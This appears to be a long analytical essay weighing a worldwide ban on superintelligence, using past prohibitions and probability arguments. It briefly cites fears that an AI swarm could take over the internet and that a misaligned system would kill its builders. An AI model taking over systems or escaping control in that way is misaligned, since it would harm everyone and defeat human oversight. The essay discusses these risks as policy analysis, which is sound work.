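The top row is probably much too high, because researchers could not test their ideas in large training runs and the ban would shrink the market that pays for better chips. Even so, a ban that did not cover research would leave a much larger overhang than one that did not cover chips, although the debate in 2023 was mostly about hardware.

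These factors describe the jump from the day the ban began. AI would not be more capable in year ten than it would have been without a ban, since companies would then have had the same chips and ideas, and more money and practice. But the world would lose the gradual progress in between. A legislature could restore some of that by lifting the ban in steps, for instance by tripling the compute ceiling every year and stopping if something went wrong. Belrose doubted that politicians would be so patient, because countries outside the ban would be catching up and every month of delay would look like a defeat. That is a good objection to a national ban, but a weaker one to a ban that every country has joined.

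The argument also assumes that progress is gradual when nobody interferes. Belrose had reasons to think so in 2023, including the diminishing returns from adding compute. By September 2026, Amodei was writing that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. He feared that within six to twelve months a swarm like the one in July might be able to take over the entire internet. His company sells these systems, so he is not a neutral judge of their power. But if he is even roughly right, a dangerous jump could also happen without a ban, and an overhang counts against a ban only if the jump after the ban ends would be worse.

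### Who would hold the power

Belrose and Barnett both feared that a worldwide ban could lead to tyranny. For as long as the ban lasted, the authority enforcing it would have to watch everyone and be strong enough to defeat any company or government that resisted. Its leaders might come to use these powers for other purposes, and because the authority would cover the whole world, no free country would be left to oppose it or take in refugees. The resulting dictatorship might last indefinitely, which Belrose counts as an existential catastrophe in its own right.

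The claim that a ban needs a single authority is doubtful. Under MIRI's draft treaty, the United States and China would each check compliance independently, and neither wants to be ruled by the other. This rivalry protects nations better than it protects their citizens, since two governments can cooperate on AI while each oppresses its own people.

A ban that lets development resume once it is safe concentrates more power than a simple prohibition. Carlsmith distinguishes between *red-lighting*, which only halts progress, and *green-lighting*, which approves further steps once they are safe. Inspectors can enforce a halt by counting chips and monitoring how they are used. To approve the next step, an international body would need to evaluate the most advanced systems, and participating countries might have to share algorithms and other secrets. Ball predicts that only a specially authorised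 group could then do the research, which would give it a monopoly and perhaps make it a global cartel of governments. Carlsmith, who favours trying hard to restrain AI development, is most worried about this concentration of power.

Slower and milder rules raise the same problem. When Amodei proposed that an agency should be able to extend the waiting period between models, the start-up founder Brivael Le Pogam objected that Amodei had spent pages on aligning AI and none on aligning the officials who would control it, according to Freedom Bunker. Governments also take such powers without a ban. Miotti recounts that in 2026 the Trump administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using Fable 5, a scaled-back version of Mythos, and that Anthropic had to disable both models as a result. Power over AI is becoming more concentrated with or without a ban, so the strength of this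 objection depends on how much concentration a ban would add.

### What people would go without

Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If AI could bring cures sooner, an assessment of a ban has to include the people who would die waiting for them.

A rough calculation shows how much a delay must lower the risk of extinction to be worthwhile. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose, generously, that a safe superintelligence would prevent half of these deaths, so that each year of delay means 30 million more deaths. With about eight billion people alive, lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point saves 80 million lives in expectation. On these figures, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by about 0.4 percentage points, and a ten-year delay if it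 lowers the risk by about four. The calculation leaves out future generations, which would strengthen the case for delay, and other disasters that AI might prevent, which would weaken it.

Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, a reply to Miotti, focuses on other disasters that AI might help prevent. People could use AI to design a deadly virus, but they could also use it to design a vaccine against all such viruses, and a ban might block both. The essay makes the same point about asteroids, climate change and the collapse of supply chains. These disasters do belong in the comparison, but most are either slow or very unlikely in any given decade, so they count heavily against a permanent ban but only a little against a ten-year one.

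Tegmark replies that people can have most of the benefits without superintelligence. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins far better than any human and helps discover drugs, and nobody fears it will seize power. Self-driving cars could save over a million lives a year. He would rather have such controllable tools now and superintelligence in 20 years, if it is safe by then, than rush to build it in three.

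Ball doubts that a law could separate the two so neatly. By about 2030, he expects there to be a system that has solved the outstanding problems of mathematics, does a century of science in a decade and reasons about law better than any lawyer, without posing the dangers that Tegmark fears. He thinks most legal definitions of superintelligence would forbid it. If he is right, a ban would lose close to the full 30 million lives a year in the calculation, but the loss would be much smaller if narrow tools can do most of the medical work. Nobody knows yet, though the best general models of 2026 do more kinds of scientific work than AlphaFold could, which favours Ball's view.

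### Banning or slowing down

People who accept that the danger is real disagree about whether to forbid superintelligence or approach it more slowly. Miotti holds that slowing down would not reduce the threat of extinction. In his Persuasion article, he says there is no technical solution in sight for keeping people in control of AI vastly smarter than they are, and that research on controlling AI is falling further behind.

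Amodei thinks AI development can be made safe. He argues that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers spend it on alignment. He would use the time to run companies more carefully, study what happens inside models and test them for longer. He also wants to keep China from overtaking the United States, so the time he hopes to gain depends partly on keeping advanced chips out of China.

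The two positions follow from different guesses about how fast safety research can go. Suppose that superintelligence leads to catastrophe half the time if developers build it before solving the safety problems, and never if they solve them first. An optimist might give developers a 60% chance of solving them in time, and 80% with two extra years. The delay then halves the risk, from 20% to 10%. A pessimist might say 5% and 10%. The delay then reduces the risk only from 47.5% to 45%, and a pessimist would understandably not be satisfied with that. Still, Miotti's claim that slowing down does *nothing* goes too far, since it would be true only if two more years of research did not improve the odds at all.

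The effect of Amodei's proposed 60- to 90-day wait depends on how fast companies are moving. If a company takes six months to get from one model to the next, a 90-day wait extends this to about nine months, so four generations take three years instead of two. If AI systems cut the six months to one, the same wait means four generations take sixteen months instead of four. The true effect would be smaller, because engineers could do other work during the wait. The rule would still slow progress most when progress is fastest, which is why Amodei compares it to a control rod in a nuclear reactor.

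A waiting period by itself ends whether or not the new model is safe. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that some safety experts think Amodei's plan would fail to stop the most dangerous advances, and that Casar responded to it by renewing his call for a ban. But the same article says the plan also includes safety thresholds that companies would have to meet before advancing further. If a regulator set the thresholds so high that no company could meet them, the slowdown would become a conditional ban. OpenAI's leaders suggest that even successful alignment research might not be enough, because something vastly beyond human understanding could be beyond human control even if its makers had aligned it perfectly (quoted in The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*).

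A permanent ban, such as the one on superintelligence in the Sanders–Casar bill, avoids any argument about when a system is safe enough, but it rules out the benefits of superintelligence forever, and every future government would have to keep it in place. A conditional ban leaves those benefits possible and gives companies a reason to pay for safety research, since that is how they would get the ban lifted. However, somebody has to decide when the condition is met.

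Tegmark and Ball spent much of their debate on this. Tegmark wants to treat AI like other dangerous industries, in which companies have to prove to independent experts that their products are safe. He said the law need not define superintelligence, just as American drug regulators have no special rule against medicines like thalidomide, which caused babies to be born without limbs, because they require trials that would reveal any serious harm. A company that wants to build a nuclear reactor must likewise show by calculation that a meltdown will happen less than once in 10,000 years.

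Ball replied that no company can prove a negative. Aviation regulators check that a plane's turbine blades and thousands of other parts meet technical standards, rather than asking for proof that it will never crash. Engineers wrote those standards after decades of experience, and nobody has such standards for general AI. He also expected a powerful regulator to stray from its task, because threatened industries would press it to reject models that put people out of work. He would rather let courts award damages for harm that AI causes and turn the lessons into standards over the following decade or so.

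Ball conceded that lawsuits cannot deal with the worst cases. If a model helped someone start a pandemic that did $100 trillion of damage, its developer would go bankrupt long before it could pay for the damage. Tegmark built on this, arguing that people can learn from mistakes with cars or fire, but not with a technology for which even one mistake would be unacceptable. Ball's objection is still serious for a conditional ban, because if nobody can say what would count as evidence of safety, the condition can never be met and the ban is effectively permanent.

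The two also began from very different estimates of the danger. When the host asked Ball for his probability of doom, he said 0.01%, though he later wrote that he had made the number up on the spot because he does not consider the concept serious. At 0.01%, even a perfect ban would save only 800,000 lives in expectation, a small fraction of the number who might die because of a single year's delay. Someone who puts the probability at 20% can accept many of Ball's criticisms of regulators and still want the ban.

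Carlsmith suggests a middle course, which is to "build the brakes" now and use them if the evidence of danger grows. This appeals to people who are unsure how fast safety research can progress, because it lets them wait and see. But the option may not last. *The Closing Window* (2026) examines developments that could make it harder for governments to restrain AI later. Scher and colleagues name some of them, including the spread of hardware to more places and AI systems that rapidly improve their successors. A government that chooses to slow down first and ban later would therefore need to start tracking chips during the slowdown, or it might no longer be able to enforce the ban.

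## What earlier prohibitions achieved

No government has tried to ban superintelligence, so there is no record of how often such bans succeed. Governments have banned other dangerous things, from germ weapons to the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and forecasters can check their estimates against these cases. But the results varied so much that an estimate depends heavily on which cases the forecasters choose.

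### Do treaties work at all?

The broadest evidence concerns treaties in general. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) reviews 224 studies that measured what a treaty achieved, found through a search of 11 databases. It pools the 82 better studies in a meta-analysis, a statistical method for combining separate results. The evidence covers 53 of the more than 250,000 treaties that exist.

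Trade and finance treaties consistently did what governments intended. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime matters and security had no measurable effect on average, and a few may have done harm. Poirier and Hoffman's *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for policymakers, singles out the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, which studies linked to more child labour. It suggests that repressive governments sign such treaties for the diplomatic credit and lose little by ignoring them. Studies linked the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, a trade treaty, to less child labour.

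The researchers also compared four features that negotiators can write into a treaty: complaint procedures, oversight, transparency rules, and enforcement mechanisms such as financial sanctions or expulsion. Outside trade and finance, only enforcement mechanisms were associated with better results. According to their published protocol, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, the researchers had planned to compare policy areas and enforcement before they saw the data, so they probably did not single out enforcement just because it happened to look good. The finding is evidence against relying on inspections alone, though the MIRI draft treaty does not do so.

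But these results are less precise than they sound. To combine studies of pollution with studies of torture, the researchers converted each result into a z-statistic:

z = estimated effect / standard error

The z-statistic is the estimated effect divided by its standard error, which measures the uncertainty of the estimate. It therefore indicates how clearly a study can distinguish an effect from zero, not how large the effect is. Suppose one treaty cuts pollution by an estimated 2%, with a standard error of 0.5 percentage points, and another cuts it by an estimated 40%, with a standard error of 30. Their z-statistics are 4 and 1.3, so the treaty with the smaller estimated effect has the higher z. For the same reason, "no measurable effect" may only mean that researchers had too little data. Governments that accept sanctions may also have intended to comply anyway, in which case adding sanctions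 to another treaty would achieve less than a comparison of treaties with and without them suggests.

Studies that measured a treaty's effects from its signing found the largest effects, those that measured from ratification found much smaller ones, and those that measured from entry into force found none, Hoffman writes in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. He thinks treaties work mainly by changing what governments consider normal. Governments may instead change their behaviour early, so that a study starting later misses the change. Either way, an AI treaty might do some good before it becomes binding, which the three-step chain would not count.

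Studies like these provide little evidence about how well a ban would work on something that does not yet exist. Researchers can count child labourers before and after a treaty, but the number of superintelligent systems is zero now and might stay at zero for years even under a useless ban. An average effect is also a poor guide when a single violator could cause the danger. The review is more useful for judging the design of a ban. It gives a reason to expect little from a ban without penalties, and perhaps to begin negotiations with a few countries, since treaties from smaller forums tended to do better.

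### Biological weapons

Governments agreed to the Biological Weapons Convention easily. President Nixon had already given up the American biological weapons programme in 1969. The treaty opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and entered into force on 26 March 1975, according to *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024). More than 180 countries have joined. It helped that many military officers thought germs made poor weapons because they were slow and hard to aim. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) argues that states weigh a weapon's military value against its "perceived horribleness", and that most successful bans cover weapons that are not especially effective.

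Enforcement of the Biological Weapons Convention failed badly. The treaty has no formal system of verification, and the Soviet Union, one of its three official custodians, expanded its own weapons programme after signing in 1972. In 1973 it created Biopreparat, a network of laboratories disguised as a civilian drug business. Ken Alibek, its former deputy head, later said that it employed more than 30,000 people. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, whose deaths Soviet officials blamed on contaminated meat. Western governments got a detailed picture of the programme only when a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992.

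Biopreparat seriously weakens the argument that a superintelligence project would need too many people to stay secret. Tens of thousands of people worked there, yet it took a defector to expose it. Alibek said he had believed the Americans were cheating too, until he toured their sites in 1991. Without inspections, even a country that obeyed the treaty could not prove that it did. Negotiators worked on an inspection protocol through the 1990s, but the United States rejected it in 2001, partly because it thought the measures were too weak to catch cheats.

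It is hard to say whether the Biological Weapons Convention made the world safer. No country openly has a biological weapons programme today, and none is known to have used such weapons on a large scale since the convention took effect in 1975. But most armies had little use for them in the first place, and the Soviet Union, the one superpower that wanted them, built them despite having joined the convention.

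### Ozone-depleting chemicals

Chemists warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone layer. British scientists reported the hole over Antarctica in 1985. On 16 September 1987, 24 countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which entered into force in 1989. At first it only required them to halve CFC production by the end of the century, but amendments in 1990 and 1992 turned this limit into a full phase-out. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined.

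Members of the Montreal Protocol restricted trade in ozone-depleting chemicals with countries outside the treaty, and rich members paid poorer ones to switch to substitutes. Some producers still cheated. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned gas, had been rising since about 2012, and measurements in South Korea and Japan later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions had fallen back by 2019. Scientists could detect the gas without China's permission because it drifts across borders and anyone with the right instruments can sample the air, whereas an AI training run emits nothing comparable for other countries to measure.

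The Montreal Protocol has eliminated about 98% of ozone-depleting substances, and UN scientists expect the ozone layer over Antarctica to recover to its 1980 condition by around 2066. A success this large is hard to see in an average for all environmental treaties.

One explanation is that governments wanted much the same thing. Some scholars call a problem "benign" when the parties' preferences match, and *The politics of multilateral environmental agreements lessons from 20 years of INEA* cites one who considers ozone a benign problem for the European Community. But that may be hindsight, since European governments resisted deep cuts until 1987. Preferences converged partly because chemical companies, above all DuPont, saw that they could sell substitutes. AI companies have no harmless substitute that would give them everything they hope to gain from superintelligence, although narrow tools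 for medicine or engineering might provide some of it.

### Nuclear weapons

In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them today, although dozens could build a bomb. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, passed partly because it exempted the five countries that already had nuclear weapons. A worldwide ban on superintelligence could not win over the leading countries in this way, because it would have to stop them too.

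Under the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check that members without nuclear weapons use their nuclear material peacefully. *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, an essay from the American think tank CSIS, finds that no country has built a bomb while under these inspections, though some came close. In 1991, coalition forces found that Iraq had a complete weapon design and 36 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, more than the 25 kilograms the agency considers enough for a bomb. The agency then got wider powers to look for undeclared sites, but it largely missed a Syrian reactor that Israel bombed in 2007. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a weapon in 2006.

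Researchers disagree about how much the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) has limited the spread of nuclear weapons. Of 13 statistical studies, six linked it to less proliferation, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship, according to CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*. Countries that don't want nuclear weapons have good reason to join, so members would pursue them less often even if the treaty had no effect. To reduce this problem, Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu compared members with non-members that had seemed about equally likely to join. They estimated that the chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year was 6.65% for non-members and 1.14% for members. This comparison cannot be perfect, because governments hide their nuclear ambitions. The treaty probably helped, but nobody can say how many new nuclear powers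 it prevented.

Conditions for such agreements have also worsened. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) examined 128 arms control agreements and found that nearly 40% had no oversight. Governments concluded 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. New START, which limited American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026 without a successor. An estimate based on the treaties of the 1990s would therefore overstate what rival governments will accept now.

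### Heritable human genome editing

Editing an embryo's genes produces changes that the resulting child can pass on. About 75 countries had prohibited this by 2020, though there is no global treaty against it. A 1997 European convention forbids it, and since 2015 the US Congress has stopped the drug regulator from considering trials. China's 2003 rules also forbade it, though no Chinese criminal law dealt with it specifically.

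In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the embryos of twin girls to make them resistant to HIV. A third child with edited genes was born the following year. In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan for practising medicine illegally. In 2021 a new Chinese law made implanting edited embryos a crime in its own right.

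The authorities did not find out about He Jiankui's experiment in time to prevent the births of the gene-edited children, and the world learned of it through journalists and He's own publicity. A more discreet scientist might have escaped punishment. But nobody else has publicly claimed to have repeated the experiment, so the prohibition survived its first known violation and may have become stronger. It probably reduced the number of edited children, though doctors also had little reason to take the risk, because couples can usually avoid passing on inherited diseases by selecting embryos instead.

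### The European Union's forbidden uses of AI

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act is the most prominent ban on AI uses already in force. It has applied since 2 February 2025, almost four years after the European Commission proposed the law. Among other things, it bars governments and companies from scoring people by their social behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified treatment, predicting crimes from personality profiles alone, inferring employees' emotions at work except for medical or safety reasons, and building face-recognition databases by collecting pictures indiscriminately from the internet. Since August 2025, violators have faced fines of up to €35 million or, for companies, 7% of worldwide turnover if that is higher.

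Many member states missed the August 2025 deadline for naming the authorities that enforce the EU AI Act, and by the end of that year none seems to have announced a fine under Article 5, which contains the Act's prohibitions. The lack of fines could mean that companies are complying or that nobody is checking.

An older case suggests that a ban would likely be difficult to apply to foreign developers. Data-protection authorities in Italy, Greece and France each fined the American company Clearview AI €20 million in 2022 for collecting Europeans' faces from the internet, and the Dutch authority fined it €30.5 million in 2024. Clearview has no office in the EU and argued that European law did not apply to it. Superintelligence developers outside a ban's jurisdiction could make the same argument. In other respects, Article 5 of the EU AI Act is a weak precedent, because it regulates the sale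 and use of certain systems but not research, and because few companies depended on the practices it prohibits.

### Technologies that people left alone

There is evidence of restraint other than prohibitions. The research group AI Impacts has looked for technologies that people held back despite their promise of large gains. Its *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* summarises three case studies by Jeffrey Heninger.

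Reflecting sunlight away from the Earth (geoengineering) might bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost a thousandth as much, but opposition from scientists and activists has prevented most research. American safety rules made nuclear power plants about ten times as expensive to build. Human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine quickly, might have brought forward the Covid vaccines by more than a month and saved many thousands of lives, but the first one for Covid took place only after regulators had approved several vaccines.

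These cases suggest that social norms can outweigh a very large incentive, especially when regulators get blamed for accidents but get no credit for benefits. AI Impacts points out that most of the gains in these cases would have gone to the public, which weakens the comparison with AI. A vaccine company could not have charged for all the lives it would have saved by finishing a month early, whereas AI companies and their investors expect to keep much of what they earn.

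The legal scholar Matthijs Maas gives a longer list in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), including radiological "death dust", nuclear-powered aircraft, weather weapons and a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. He thinks people underestimate how often restraint occurs because they remember the weapons that states built and forget the ones they abandoned. He also warns against too much optimism about AI. Restraint came more easily when a technology took many years to yield benefits, had no profitable uses along the way and belonged to a single institution, and none of these conditions holds for AI.

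### The trouble with collecting successes

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* set out to find cases in which people resisted a tempting technology. This is a sensible way to learn how restraint happens, but it cannot show how often, because that also depends on how many technologies were dangerous and tempting in total. If a researcher finds 20 technologies that people gave up because of the danger, the rate of restraint could be 80% (20 out of 25) or 5% (20 out of 400).

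Some apparent successes may also not be real ones. Nuclear-powered aircraft needed heavy shielding and had rivals that worked better, so engineers might have dropped them even if they had been safe. Maas replies that people are too quick to assume, after the fact, that an abandoned technology would never have worked. It is often impossible to tell from the surviving documents whether a technology was abandoned because it was dangerous or because it was impractical. A project abandoned in one country is also weak evidence of global restraint if another country went ahead.

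A list of cases for estimating how often actors hold back should include everyone who was tempted to go ahead. *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?* (Bleek, 2017) comes close to such a list for nuclear weapons. It counts 31 countries that had at least explored a weapons programme, 17 that had launched one, and 10 that had acquired deliverable weapons. So 68% of the countries that explored a programme never acquired deliverable weapons, compared with about 41% of those that launched one. The lower figure is the better guide to how companies already building advanced AI will behave. Neither figure measures the effect of a ban, since many countries gave up for other reasons.

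### How closely AI resembles the earlier cases

The table compares the four cases with superintelligence on the features that matter most for a ban. The entries for superintelligence assume that it is possible and as dangerous as supporters of a ban fear.

| | Gain from breaking the rule | Ease of copying | Scarce ingredient | Worst result of one violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Small for most armies | Germs multiply, but making weapons takes skill | None | A pandemic |
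| CFCs | Modest, because substitutes exist | Easy for a chemical plant | None | Slightly slower recovery |
| Nuclear weapons | Large | Hard | Enriched uranium or plutonium | Nuclear war |
| Genome editing | Small so far | Fairly easy for a fertility laboratory | None | Harm to a few children and their descendants |
| Superintelligence | Enormous, if it obeys its owner | Very easy once somebody has the files | AI chips | Human extinction |

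The commercial and military value of AI counts heavily against a ban. None of the four cases shows governments stopping something that both their largest companies and their generals badly wanted. But if leaders came to share Scher's view that a misaligned system would kill its builders too, the temptation to build one would be closer to the temptation to build germ weapons.

In *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, Heninger argues that governments can prevent an invention much more easily than its spread, because imitators already have a design and know that it works. This supports banning superintelligence before anyone builds it. It also makes the first violation more serious, because a thief could copy the finished system in hours, whereas a country that steals a bomb design still has to enrich uranium.

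AI most resembles nuclear weapons in its reliance on chips, a scarce physical ingredient that inspectors can count. But limits on compute become less effective as training methods improve, whereas 25 kilograms of uranium has the same potential as it did in 1970.

The most important difference between AI and the earlier cases is how much damage a single violation could do. All four prohibitions survived cheating because each known violation did limited harm. AI Impacts makes a similar point about nuclear power, where two plants are roughly twice as dangerous as one. If a single AI system could endanger everyone, regulating AI as successfully as nuclear power would still be inadequate. This matters less if a secret laboratory needs years and several large training runs, because governments may have time to stop it, as they had with CFC-11.

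A ban that ends once AI is safe would also be new. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) compared major nuclear, biological and environmental treaties and found that none sets conditions for ending the whole agreement. Most only set out how a dissatisfied country can leave. When the NPT came up for renewal in 1995, after 25 years, its members extended it indefinitely, but they did not have to judge whether a technology had become safe.

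### How the choice of cases changes the estimate

A *reference class* is the set of past cases a forecaster uses for comparison, and a *base rate* is how often the outcome occurred in that set. The low base rate for bills becoming law, for example, applies only to the first step of the chain. For the later steps, a forecaster can get very different answers from the same four cases by changing the definition of success.

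With so few cases, a raw percentage is misleading, since none out of four would suggest that success is impossible. A standard correction, Laplace's rule of succession, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure:

estimate = (successes + 1) / (cases + 2)

| Question about the four prohibitions | Yes | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Did everyone obey? | 0 of 4 | 17% |
| Did the authorities stop the best-known violation within ten years? | 2 of 4 (CFCs, genome editing) | 50% |
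| Did the rule probably reduce the harm? | 3 of 4 (all but biological weapons) | 67% |

Suppose a ban has a 50% chance of passing. If we judge the four earlier cases by whether the rule reduced the harm, the probability is 0.67 and covers both enforcement and effectiveness, so the chance that a ban passes and works is 0.5 × 0.67, or about 33%. If we judge them by whether everyone obeyed, the probability is 0.17 and covers only enforcement, so we also need the chance that an enforced ban would be effective. If that is also 50%, the result is 0.5 × 0.17 × 0.5, or about 4%. The two estimates differ by a factor of eight, though they rest on the same facts about the same four cases.

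Neither number deserves much trust, because four famous cases are not a random sample. But the comparison shows that a forecaster has to decide which question applies. If one hidden project could cause a catastrophe, it is the question about perfect obedience, and the record there is poor. If violators need years and large sites, the question about stopping them fits better. Somebody who only hopes that a ban will delay dangerous AI can reasonably use the third question, which gives the most favorable results for bans.

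The estimate would change again with a different set of past prohibitions. Counting only agreements that the United States and China both joined would remove most national bans, and counting only profitable technologies would remove most weapons. A set made up of bans on copying digital files would lower the estimate, since those bans have not stopped film piracy. No set can include a prohibition whose failure killed everyone, because nobody would be left to record it, so humanity's survival of every broken ban so far is weak evidence that it would survive the next one.

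## Multiplying the steps without underestimating the result

Barnett's forecast of a 10% to 50% chance that the law will delay advanced AI by more than ten years comes from his essay *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023). An online commenter replied that the true figure was practically zero. A worldwide pause, he argued, needs ten powers to agree: the European Union, Britain, China, Russia, Israel, Saudi Arabia, the United States, Canada, Japan and Taiwan. He gave each a 20% chance of joining and multiplied:

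0.2¹⁰ ≈ 0.0000001

That is about one in ten million. His arithmetic is right, and 20% is not an absurd guess for any one government. But multiplying the same 20% ten times assumes that the governments decide independently, so the tenth would be no more likely to join even if the other nine already had.

### Ten governments and one alarm

Another participant answered that the decisions would share causes. If AI is hard to control, every government can find that out, and most people dislike powerful things they cannot control. The commenter admitted that the decisions were not independent, but he stood by his conclusion because domestic interests differ. People who fear for their jobs would have to be a majority in all ten places, and where the public has no vote, the leadership would need reasons of its own. He added that the reward for staying out grows with every power that joins, because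 a lone developer could dominate the rest.

A small model shows how much a shared cause can matter. Suppose there is a 10% chance that something, perhaps a frightening accident, alarms all ten governments at once, and that each then joins with probability 0.9. To keep each government's overall chance at the commenter's 20%, its chance of joining without the alarm has to be about 0.122:

0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.122 ≈ 0.2

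The probability that all ten join is then

0.1 × 0.9¹⁰ + 0.9 × 0.122¹⁰ ≈ 0.035

or 3.5%, about 340,000 times the commenter's figure. Nearly all of it comes from the futures with an alarm. Without one, ten governments still almost never agree.

The 10% is invented, and the answer depends heavily on it and on how governments respond to the alarm.

| Chance of a shared alarm | Each power joins if alarmed | Each power joins otherwise | All ten join |
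|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 20% | 0.00001% |
| 10% | 50% | 16.7% | 0.01% |
| 10% | 70% | 14.4% | 0.28% |
| 1% | 90% | 19.3% | 0.35% |
| 10% | 90% | 12.2% | 3.5% |
| 20% | 90% | 2.5% | 7.0% |

In every row, each government has a 20% chance of joining. The probability that all ten join can be anywhere from zero, if at least one always refuses when the others agree, to 20%, if they either all join or all refuse.

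The commenter's point about domestic interests is a reason to lower the 0.9. Lowering it to 0.7 reduces the joint probability to 0.28%, still about 28,000 times his estimate. His point about the reward is a stronger objection, because a single certain defector would reduce the joint probability to zero. But a government alarmed about losing control of AI would expect a smaller reward.

He may also have counted too many separate decisions. Most of the ten belong to the Western or the Chinese alliance system. If each alliance moved as a bloc, there would be about two decisions, and the result would be 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, even without a shared alarm.

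### Yudkowsky's multiple-stage fallacy

The best-known example of this kind of error concerns an election. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination for president. Trump would have to get through six stages, which Silver called the free-for-all, heightened scrutiny, Iowa and New Hampshire, winnowing, delegate accumulation and the endgame. In the passage reprinted in Hot Air's *Donald Trump's six stages of doom* (2015), Silver explains that 2% is what you get from a 50% chance at each stage. (More exactly, 0.5⁶ is 1.6%.)

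By late March 2016, Trump had passed four stages. Silver's numbers for the remaining two implied a 25% chance of winning the nomination, but prediction markets gave him 75%, according to Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, an entry in an online encyclopedia that Yudkowsky helped set up. The gap between these estimates is better evidence of a mistake than Trump's eventual victory, because an event with a 2% chance still happens one time in fifty. Silver's numbers did not account for Trump being a stronger candidate after passing four stages than he was the previous August.

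Yudkowsky used the case to name the multiple-stage fallacy, which he thinks involves three mistakes. One is failing to condition each probability on the earlier stages. Silver knew this rule, but it is hard to follow because people revise their beliefs much less when they imagine a surprise than when they experience one.

Forecasters also leave out other ways of reaching the outcome, or count steps that turn out to be unnecessary. Yudkowsky did not at first think this had mattered much in Silver's case, but Arbital notes that Trump won enough delegates to avoid a convention fight, so he never had to pass the sixth stage.

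Yudkowsky also complains that people avoid probabilities close to 0 or 1, so every extra stage lowers the product, and a motivated sceptic can always think of more stages. A forecaster who never goes above 80% for any stage cannot give a ten-stage outcome more than 11%, however likely it is. The markets' 75% for Trump in March 2016 implied roughly an 80% chance that he would win enough delegates and a 90% chance that the convention would then nominate him. Readers who have learned to distrust confident forecasts might have called both numbers too high.

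Silver later accepted much of the criticism. *The One Huuuuuge Thing Donald Trump Taught Nate Silver About Big Data* (Morris, 2016) reports his admission that the early percentages were subjective odds rather than the output of a statistical model. The modern nomination process dates only from 1972, so he had too little data to build one. The MetaFilter post *We didn’t just get unlucky* (2016) quotes him as saying that 2% or 5% was too low but that 10% or 15% would have been entirely appropriate. Conditional probabilities that rise as Trump survives, such as 50, 60, 70, 75, 85 and 90%, multiply to 12%. By Silver's own standard, the original estimate was too low by a factor of five to seven. That is a serious error, but much smaller than the error a shared cause can produce in the ten-powers calculation.

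### In defence of multiplying

Yudkowsky concluded that nobody should reason this way. The programmer Jeff Kaufman disagreed in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016). Kaufman had estimated the chance that cryonics, freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later, would work for him, and Yudkowsky had called the estimate "absolutely ridiculous and egregious".

Kaufman replied that he had made every probability conditional on the earlier steps, and had said so in a footnote. For instance, he thought it unlikely that simulating his brain would be too expensive, because a civilisation able to scan the brain would probably also have cheap computers. He had considered one other route, physical revival, and put it below 0.1%. He granted that his first version had too many categories of "other" problems, which together gave a 75% chance of failure, but he had since corrected this. He was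 not a motivated sceptic, because he had wanted cryonics to work and, before doing the sums, had chosen the probability at which he would sign up.

He also gave an example of the method working. Companies routinely estimate how many visitors to a website will buy something by splitting the purchase into steps, and they do much better this way than by guessing the total. If 10% of visitors put an item in the basket and 30% of those pay, 3% of visitors buy. The method works here because the company counts the 30% only among people who have already filled a basket, so it gets a conditional probability without having to imagine the condition. Forecasters can't do this for a superintelligence ban, because nobody can count how often governments enforce one after passing it.

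A more basic defence is that the product formula is a theorem, so when an estimate comes out wrong, the fault lies in the inputs or in a step that was never necessary. In the ten-powers model, the first government joins with probability 0.2. If it joins, that is evidence of an alarm, so the second then joins with probability 0.47, the third with 0.79, the fourth with 0.88 and each of the others with about 0.9. Multiplying these ten numbers gives 3.5%, as before. The commenter's mistake was to use 0.2 for all ten governments.

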